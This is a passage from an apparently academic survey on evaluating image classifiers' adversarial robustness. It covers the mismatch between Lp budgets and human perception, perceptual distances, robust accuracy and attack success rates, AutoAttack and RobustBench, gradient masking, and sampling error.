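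In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) extended the work and asked 40 people to label the altered digits. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. Under L0, the attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, and the successful attacks changed 25.9 pixels on average. Under L∞, it succeeded on 21% of digits at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand under the same L∞ limits, and succeeded on 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. The automatic attack's success rate therefore greatly understates how many digits a person can change at 0.4.

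On the successful examples, robust models agreed with the new human labels less often than an ordinary network did. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed on 33% of the examples, while a model trained with PGD at that budget agreed on none. On the L0 examples, the ordinary network agreed on 80%, and five robust models agreed on 27% to 58%. The samples are small because each automatic attack produced only 100 images, and these figures exclude the unsuccessful ones.

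Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model proven to keep the correct label for 87% of MNIST test images under every L∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model's label stays constant even where the perturbation has changed the digit.

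MNIST helps explain how a model can be so insensitive and still score well. Its digits are centred and upright, so crude properties predict the class better than they would for handwriting in general. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is fairly predictive of an 8, and remains so under L∞ perturbations of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted digits during training to make such shortcuts less useful. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network.

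### What this implies for the budget

For each image x, Tramèr and colleagues define the distance at which the correct label first changes:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : x+\delta \text{ clearly shows a different class}\}$$

If the budget is larger than ε*(x), a perfectly robust model must give a wrong answer somewhere in the ball. If it is smaller, the test leaves out larger changes that are also harmless. The threshold also varies between images. Tramèr and colleagues covered a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, whereas random noise of the same size left the bird clearly visible. Hiding an object that fills only a small part of a picture takes even less change.

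A better distance would solve the problem if images of the same class were always closer to each other than to images of any other class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With one labelled example per class, it would classify every new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Any practical distance is therefore an approximation.

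Several results give a rough idea of how customary L∞ budgets compare with ε*. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 32/255 turn CIFAR-10 images into recognisable members of other classes. They also cite a pattern of 16/255 that makes an ImageNet cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

Attacks within the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 can also change what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the model had got wrong. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of them,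 the model and most of the human raters made the same wrong prediction, often because the attack had produced a clear picture of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

If people labelled all the valid images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. In that case 100% is not a sensible target, and the model's 73.71% is closer to human performance than it looks. Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy rises to 79.49%. These estimates depend on the judgments of three raters from the research team, who were looking at very small pictures.

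The number of invalid images also depends on the model under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. The assumption that a small Lp distance means a harmless change may therefore become less reliable as models become more robust.

### Measuring visible change

People can notice a change and still give the image the correct label, so visibility needs a separate measurement. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that process images and text, all with a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Ten people each saw 40 attacked images, were told that half were unaltered, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because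 everyone had to pick half the images, these figures rank the attacks by visibility but do not show what share of the altered images people would normally notice. In a separate test that included real unaltered images, people flagged 42% of the images from one of the least visible attacks at a budget of 16, and 27.4% at a budget of 8.

Image-quality measures are designed to capture such differences. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which on the 0-to-1 scale is −10 log₁₀(MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error. For images of a fixed size, PSNR depends only on the L2 distance, so it adds no information. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a PSNR of about 30 decibels, whatever pattern the changes form.

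The structural similarity index (SSIM) does depend on the pattern. It compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For one window,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{(2\bar{x}\,\bar{x}' + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\bar{x}^2 + \bar{x}'^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average pixel value, $\sigma_x^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance between the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

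Two changes with the same L2 and L∞ distances can have different effects on structural similarity (SSIM). For a smooth grey patch with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, brightening every pixel by 8/255 gives an SSIM of 0.998, ignoring the stabilizing constants. Raising half the pixels and lowering the other half by the same amount, in a pattern unrelated to the patch, gives 0.84.

SSIM also fails in some cases. Sharif and colleagues found that the horse and its slightly rotated and shifted copy scored only 0.36. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of itself.

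Other measures focus on colour. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) uses CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look to people. The paper computes this difference at each pixel, then takes the L2 norm across all pixels.

### Distances based on movement and learned features

Wasserstein distance treats brightness as material that can be moved between pixels, and measures the least work needed to turn one image into the other. After scaling both images to the same total brightness, it is

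$$W(x,x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \;\; \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j$$

Here $\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and $C_{ij}$ is usually the distance between their positions. Suppose a single white pixel on a black background moves one place to the right. The Wasserstein distance is 1, and it would be 10 if the pixel moved ten places. The L2 distance is 1.41 in both cases.

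Wasserstein distance suits small shifts but takes a lot of computation, because the plan Π has over a million entries for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter's 2019 work on Wasserstein attacks, cited in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond $\ell_p$ Metrics* (2022), therefore uses an approximate method to keep images within the budget. The scaling step also makes the distance insensitive to an overall change in brightness.

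Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares images inside a trained neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, define it as

$$d(x,x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{hw}) \big\|_2^2$$

Both images go through the same network. At several layers $l$, the computation scales each image's list of internal values at each position $(h, w)$ to length one. It then multiplies the differences between the two lists by weights $w_l$, squares the results and adds them up. Finally, it averages these totals over the $H_l \times W_l$ positions and sums the averages over the layers. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements.

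In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed people a small image patch with two distorted versions and asked which was closer to the original. They scored each distance by how often it agreed with individual choices. L2 scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%. Three networks trained to classify images scored between 67.0% and 68.9%, even before the weights were fitted. People's agreement with one another was 73.9% on the same scale, so the best of these networks closed about half the gap between L2 and people. The distortions included blur, noise, compression and warping, but no adversarial perturbations.

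That omission matters because LPIPS itself relies on a neural network. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that attackers can fool both LPIPS and a newer measure, DreamSim. The paper builds its own measure from versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, that are more resistant to attack. An earlier alternative limits how fast the perceptual distance can change as the input changes. This makes it possible to prove robustness, but the proof again requires a limit on the size of the input change.

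### Can these measures sort attacks into groups?

If attacks that perturb images in similar ways also had similar effects, a tester could group them and run only one attack from each group. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024), in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, looked for such groups among 12 attacks. They ran the attacks in 222 configurations against two classifiers, using 100 CIFAR-10 images, which produced 22,200 attacked images for each classifier. For each attacked image, they computed the four Lp distances and eight image-quality measures, and recorded whether the attack succeeded and whether each of two detection programs flagged the image.

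Puccetti and colleagues then grouped the images by their 12 measurements. They also trained a model on the measurements from one attack and checked whether it could predict success or detection for another. Only Boundary and HopSkipJump, which both work from the predicted labels alone, stayed close together on both classifiers. FGSM and the basic iterative method, a repeated version of FGSM, were close on one classifier but far apart in the grouping on the other. For PGD, measurements from other attacks did not help predict detection.

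Puccetti and colleagues concluded that leaving out any attack can compromise an evaluation. Their results do not rule out better groupings, because the study did not include SSIM or LPIPS and several of its measures overlap. For example, two are rescaled root-mean-square errors.

### Does robustness carry over?

Training against one norm often improves robustness under others. *Adversarial examples and where to find them* reports that L∞ training is surprisingly effective at this. Tramèr and colleagues found that an MNIST model trained against L2 perturbations was among the most robust under L0. A model can improve and still be weak, like the L∞ models that kept less than 9% accuracy when an attacker could recolour 20 pixels.

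A model that is robust at one budget may not be robust at a slightly larger one under the same norm. An MNIST model trained with PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. Excessive invariance extends beyond the training budget. Tramèr and colleagues found that a model trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an ordinary network to invariance-based attacks of 0.3 and above.

Changes outside the Lp family are harder still. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models trained against L∞ attacks remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. It also lists attacks that are hard even to describe mathematically, such as those using printed eyeglass frames, stickers and 3D-printed objects. It argues that any single, easily defined type of perturbation is probably not enough.

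A tester can cover several norms by counting an image as robust only if the model withstands attacks under each of them. This combined accuracy cannot be calculated from the separate scores. A model with 60% robust accuracy under L∞ and 60% under L2 could have anywhere from 20% to 60% under both.

### The case for keeping Lp

Lp distances have practical advantages over the alternatives. Two laboratories that measure the same pair of images get the same number, whereas an LPIPS value depends on the network and weights. Lp distances take almost no time to compute, and simple formulas bring an attacked image back within an L2 or L∞ budget. Proofs of robustness are also much easier when a norm defines the allowed set. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) says norms are used partly because they are convenient, but adds that some preserve labels better than others. Under L1, his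 closest pair of MNIST digits with different labels was a 7 and a 9, only 19.9 apart. Their L∞ distance was 0.996, almost the maximum, which supports the common choice of L∞.

An Lp test can find genuine failures even if it doesn't match human perception exactly. If a small perturbation makes the model misclassify a picture that still clearly shows a cat, the model has failed at something people do easily. Even at the large L2 distance of 6, participants in the study by Sharif and colleagues labelled 89% of ordinary attacked images correctly. Despite their criticism, Jacobsen and colleagues call robustness under Lp norms "a useful benchmark task".

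This argument supports counting a failed test against a model. It gives less support to treating a high score as evidence of safety, or to training with ever larger budgets. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on MNIST with L∞ budgets even below 0.1 made models more vulnerable to invariance-based attacks than ordinary networks.

Recent work tends to keep an Lp budget and add other measurements. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) calls the relationship between pixel norms and human perception "not straightforward" and describes an attack framework that combines Lp attacks with SSIM and LPIPS. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) caps how much an L1 attack on an ImageNet classifier can change any single value. With a cap of 4/255, the attack's success rate fell only from 89.43% to 85.51%, and the attacked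 images were closer to the originals under learned perceptual distances. The paper cautions that this does not directly show people would notice the changes less.

Sharif and colleagues recommended also testing with people, and some researchers now do. *SCOOTER* (2025) is a framework for human evaluation of adversarial images made without an Lp limit. In a study for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether images had been altered, to measure how often people detect changes at L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

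## What does categorical accuracy under attack tell us?

Once a tester has fixed a norm and a budget, the usual way to report the outcome is categorical accuracy, the share of inputs whose highest-scoring class is the correct one. For N inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_i z_i(x_n) = y_n\big]$$

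The argmax is the class i with the highest logit, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

A label can be an integer or a one-hot list, which has a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If cat, dog and frog are classes 0, 1 and 2, the label of a cat is 0 as an integer and (1, 0, 0) as a one-hot list. With a one-hot label $t_n$, a prediction is correct if $\arg\max_i z_i(x_n) = \arg\max_i t_{n,i}$. The Keras library calls the measure "categorical accuracy" for one-hot labels and "sparse categorical accuracy" for integer labels, but the result is the same.

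Top-k accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the k highest-scoring ones. When the PGD attack from the worked example raised the dog logit above the cat logit, the top-1 prediction became wrong, but the top-2 prediction was still correct. ImageNet results often include top-5 accuracy because many of the 1,000 classes are similar. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked an ImageNet network with 78.0% top-1 and 93.9% top-5 accuracy. They used targeted attacks because they thought misclassification alone meant little when an attack might only turn a German shepherd into a Doberman.

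Measuring top-5 robustness requires an attack designed to push the correct class out of the top five. An attacker who only wants a wrong top label has no reason to do this, so top-5 accuracy on the resulting images overstates top-5 robustness.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is categorical accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Robust accuracy is stricter. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it as the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set Δ:

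$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_i z_i(x_n+\delta) = y_n\big]$$

If any perturbation in Δ produces a wrong label, the minimum is zero. The set Δ includes the zero perturbation, which leaves the image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Papers that propose attacks tend to report an attack success rate instead, and they do not all count it in the same way. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an untargeted attack causes errors on 300 of the 900. Among the 100 images that were wrong from the start, the attack changes 80 to a different wrong label. Robust accuracy, as far as this attack can measure it, is 600/1,000, or 60%. The success rate could be any of four numbers:

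| What counts as a success | Out of | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A correct label becomes wrong | 900 images correct at the start | 33.3% |
| A correct label becomes wrong | All 1,000 images | 30.0% |
| The label changes | All 1,000 images | 38.0% |
| The label is wrong after the attack | All 1,000 images | 40.0% |

The last two rows correspond to different definitions of an adversarial example, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call "prediction change" and "corrupted instance". A third definition, "error region", compares the prediction with the correct label of the altered image, which matters if the perturbation changes what the image shows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and small perturbations don't change the correct label. The definitions can differ widely for a classifier with 60% clean accuracy.

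If s is the success rate over the images that were correct at the start, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - s)$$

Robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack's success rate, which here is 0.9 × 0.667, or 60%. The success rate alone can mislead when comparing two models. An attack that lowers one model's accuracy from 94% to 60% has a success rate of 36.2%. If it lowers another model's accuracy from 80% to 56%, its success rate is 30%, even though the second model labels fewer images correctly both with and without the attack.

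Attack success rate and model accuracy differ even more when attacks are targeted. If an attack produces the chosen label on 250 of 1,000 images and a different wrong label on 200 more, its success rate is 25%, but the model's accuracy is at most 55%. Athalye and colleagues therefore reported both measures for ImageNet.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy depends on all the allowed perturbations, but an attack tries only some of them. If the attack finds an error, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact value for an Lp budget is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

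Several attacks together give a tighter bound if the tester counts an image as correct only when the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose one attack fools a model on two of ten images and a second fools it on two others. Accuracy is 80% under each attack, and so is the average, but the model is robust on at most six of the ten images. Croce and colleagues mention DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark that drew criticism for averaging over attacks.

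*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to the unaltered image and four attacks. One CIFAR-10 network in its comparison had 86.10% accuracy on clean images and between 51.75% and 62.29% under the individual attacks. Its accuracy was 50.38% when each image was scored by its worst result, and 49.10% under AutoAttack.

A proof can give a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes a label, whereas a successful attack gives an upper bound. For the linear score with weights 4, −1 and 8, an L∞ perturbation of size ε can shift the score by at most 13ε. If the score is 2 above the threshold for the label, no perturbation smaller than 2/13 (about 0.154) can change the label.

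Deep networks require more work. One method starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget. It then computes the range of possible outputs for every unit, layer by layer, up to the logits. If the lowest possible logit for the correct class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, no change within the budget can cause a misclassification. The calculation assumes that all units can reach their extremes at once, which they usually can't, so the ranges become too wide and the proof fails for many images that are safe.

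The share of images that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds is the certified accuracy:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

If an attack leaves 600 of 1,000 images correct and a proof covers 450, the status of the other 150 is unknown. This gap is often large. Croce and colleagues write that certified methods often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for models whose training did not prepare them for certification, and that attacks typically give much tighter bounds. Their benchmark therefore relies on attacks. (Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, is a different way to obtain guarantees.)

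### AutoAttack

A loose upper bound makes a model look more robust than it is, and the researcher who proposes a defence usually chooses the attack that determines the bound. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove most of that choice. It runs four attacks in sequence with fixed settings, each only on the images the model still classifies correctly, so an image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

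The first attack is Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, which, unlike ordinary PGD, adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress at set iterations. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising at the current step size. After each halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

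The second attack uses the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, as cross-entropy does. Croce and Hein divided the difference between two logits by another difference:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten gives −20/40, which is still −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and tries nine target classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

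When Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the step rule. With cross-entropy loss, the fixed-step version of PGD that was most often strongest left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Changing only the step rule, to Auto-PGD, lowered this to 54.00%. Changing only the loss lowered it to 50.47%, and changing both lowered it to 48.53%.

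The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of the highest loss within the budget. AutoAttack also runs it with nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that help, and may query the model up to 5,000 times.

On models with reliable gradients, the last two attacks add little. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that on his models they broke no images that Auto-PGD had not already broken. Square Attack is mainly useful when gradients are misleading, because it can succeed where the other three attacks fail.

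Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

### How RobustBench uses it

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted models independently of their developers. Croce and colleagues accept only models that a standard attack can test reliably, so a model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same output every time for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradients harder to use without adding much robustness. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that they also exclude any such defence that does work,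 which could bias the leaderboard.

AutoAttack also warns when its result may be unreliable, and outside researchers can submit results from attacks tailored to a particular model. A separate column on the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For the top CIFAR-10 model in 2021, accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack, and the lowest found was 66.56%.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool, but some reported AutoAttack results don't come from the full procedure. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench, a difference that can change a model's rank.

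### Gradient masking

Gradient-based attacks can fail on a model that is not robust. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker in one of three ways, and each way required a different change to the attack.

Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels. Athalye and colleagues ran the real step when computing the output but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step returns an image close to the one it received, the approximation can be "output equals input". Other defences alter the image at random before classifying it, so a single gradient is unreliable and the attacker averages over many random draws. The rest pass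 the image through a long chain of computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker avoids the chain by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables.

With these methods, Athalye and colleagues lowered the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, within the original papers' budgets. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. For the three defences that can also be combined with adversarial training, these figures are for the defence alone. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

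The paper also lists five results that suggest masking, because a properly working attack should not produce them:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else.
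- Random sampling within the budget finds errors where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) applied comparisons of this kind to published models and found signs of masking in two, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. Both appear in the RobustBench snapshot from late 2020, with clean accuracy of about 90% and robust accuracy of 36.64% and 36.45%. So masking can exaggerate the robustness of a model that is partly robust. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates such checks, including one that compares white-box with black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15.

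These checks can miss a weak defence. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that many-step attacks beat one-step attacks on its model and that white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and concludes that the defence does not mask gradients. In the late-2020 snapshot, the defence has 89.16% clean accuracy and 0.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three more defences there had clean accuracies between 90% and 94% and robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.26% and 0.00%. An undefended network also had 0.00% robust accuracy. The leaderboard does not show why the original tests overestimated these defences' robustness, and poorly tuned attacks could be as much the cause as gradient masking.

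Masking can also arise by accident during training. Pan studied models trained on one-step attacks, which takes much less compute than training on PGD but sometimes fails suddenly. In one run, accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches of training images. Meanwhile, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the model continued to resist the one-step attack. After the collapse, robust accuracy was as high as 86% under a 3-step attack, although the 10-step attack broke the model almost completely. A tester who ran only the weak attacks would have concluded that training was going well. The first warning sign would not have appeared either, because the many-step attack was stronger than the one-step attack, as it should be.

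### The current figures

The best CIFAR-10 model in the late-2020 snapshot had a robust accuracy of 65.87% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of 186 robust models from RobustBench, and the best now reaches 75.28%. It also compares their clean accuracy with that of ordinary models, which robustness papers rarely do. The table covers RobustBench's four Lp tracks, including CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes. Each pair lists clean accuracy first.

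| Track | Models | Average clean / robust | Most robust model, clean / robust | Average clean accuracy against the best ordinary model | Against an ordinary model of similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% / 53.44% | 93.6% / 75.28% | −12.01 points | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% / 76.36% | 95.51% / 87.28% | −7.71 points | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% / 32.12% | 75.13% / 44.78% | −29.47 points | −17.47 points |
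| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% / 46.69% | 78.80% / 62.12% | −17.88 points | −8.52 points |

Robust models lose clean accuracy on average in every track. Comparing them with the best ordinary model exaggerates the loss due to robustness, because that model usually has a different and better design. Comparing each one with an ordinary model of the same design is fairer but still imprecise. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, Bunzel had to use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. When he used only exact matches, the average loss on CIFAR-100 fell from 17.47 to 13.96 points. Some comparisons may instead understate the loss, because about a quarter of the robust models on CIFAR-10 under L∞ used extra training data that their ordinary counterparts may not have had.

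The two tracks differ less in attack success rate than in robust accuracy. Attacks break 19.6% of the images that the best CIFAR-10 model under L∞ labels correctly, and 21.2% for the best ImageNet model. The models' robust accuracies differ by 13 points, mostly because ImageNet is harder to classify even without an attack. The similar success rates don't mean the models are equally robust, because the attack budgets also differ.

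According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard could lag behind research. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues use a different type of network and report 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞, just below the record of 75.28%. Their model's clean accuracy is 95.76%, more than two points above the record holder's. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy is 0.7 points below the record, but its clean accuracy is 82.45%, against 75.13% for the record holder. A ranking by robust accuracy alone would place it second on both datasets, despite its higher clean accuracy.

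Recent work on training has not raised the record of 75.28%, which is an upper bound that new attacks could still lower. Pan's best CIFAR-10 result in 2026 is 50.45%, for a small network and a method meant to save computation. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack's users cannot tell how close it comes to the worst case, so a high score may mean a strong defence or a weak attack. They ran a large pool of attacks and recorded the smallest successful perturbation found for each image. They then built smaller combinations of attacks that come as close as possible to this result for a given amount of computation.

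The attack combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences under L2 and on up to 10 under L∞. None of these defences had been used to build the combinations. Under L1, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 defences when limited to 4,000 passes through the model, and on all 13 when allowed 12,000. The comparison covers robust accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets, so it does not establish a new record at 8/255. The best result from a pool of attacks is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because every attack in the pool may have missed the same errors.

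Pan also tested models with a newer attack based on constraint relaxation. His own CIFAR-10 models had 50.44% accuracy under this attack and 50.45% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the newer attack was stronger than AutoAttack for standard PGD training (20.81% accuracy compared with 21.44%) but weaker for another method (17.66% compared with 14.41%), so neither attack can replace the other in all cases.

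### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the images that a model might receive, so its accuracy would vary somewhat from one test set to another. If the images are independent, the standard error of an accuracy a measured on N images is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

At 75% accuracy, the standard error is 0.43 percentage points for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 1.37 points for 1,000 images. The 95% intervals are about ±0.85 and ±2.7 points. Strong attacks are slow, so researchers often test on a subset. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model, which is reasonable for detecting a ten-point difference but not a two-point difference.

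Comparing two models on the same images requires a different calculation, because an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If, out of N attacked images, the first model alone labels b correctly and the second alone labels c correctly, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/N, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}/N$. The gap between 75.28% and 74.97% is 31 images out of 10,000. It would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if b + c were less than about 250, so we can't tell from the published accuracies alone which model is more robust.

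If a model gets every attacked image wrong, or every one right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would wrongly imply certainty. A binomial bound avoids this by showing that, with no correct answers on 10,000 images, the true accuracy could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. The bound is much looser for small samples. Pan's improved training method had no sudden collapses in four runs, which he notes is consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

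None of these calculations includes the variation from training the same model again. For one fast training method in Pan's comparison, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 43.09% with a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs, ten times the sampling error. The calculations also don't account for the strength of the attack. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of accuracy under that attack, but if the attack is weak, the estimate still overstates the model's robustness.

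### What accuracy discards

Categorical accuracy records only whether the model classifies each image correctly. The weaker attack on the cat photograph brought the model close to an error but did not change the score. After a successful attack, the score is the same whether the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Two models can therefore have the same robust accuracy even if one is confident in its errors and the other is nearly undecided.

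Robust and ordinary models differ systematically in their confidence. Croce and colleagues found that robust models are significantly underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their probabilities imply. Someone who used those probabilities to decide which images a person should check would send too many for review, and couldn't detect this problem from the accuracy figures.

How close an image is to being misclassified is also informative. Pan followed 1,000 validation images through a training collapse and recorded when the model lost its robustness on each one. It tended to fail first on the images that, before the collapse and without any attack, had the smallest gap between the correct logit and the next highest. A separately trained copy of the model lost robustness on the images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

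## Fix the perturbation size, or find the smallest that succeeds?

Robust accuracy at 8/255 does not show whether the images that failed did so at 7/255 or at 1/255. To find out, a tester can search for each image's minimal perturbation, the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. For an image x with correct label y, the size of this perturbation is

$$r(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i z_i(x+\delta) \ne y \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

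If the model already misclassifies the unaltered image, r(x) is zero. The search for the smallest successful perturbation minimizes the distance needed to cause an error, whereas a fixed-budget attack maximizes the loss within a set distance. Papers usually report the median or mean distance over the test set.

### From distances to a curve

An attacker with budget ε can fool the model on an image exactly when r(x) is at most ε. Robust accuracy is therefore the share of images whose minimal perturbation is larger than the budget:

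$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_n) > \varepsilon\big]$$

Plotting accuracy under attack against the perturbation budget ε gives a robustness curve, which starts at the clean accuracy and never rises. The median minimal perturbation is the budget at which the curve falls to 50%.

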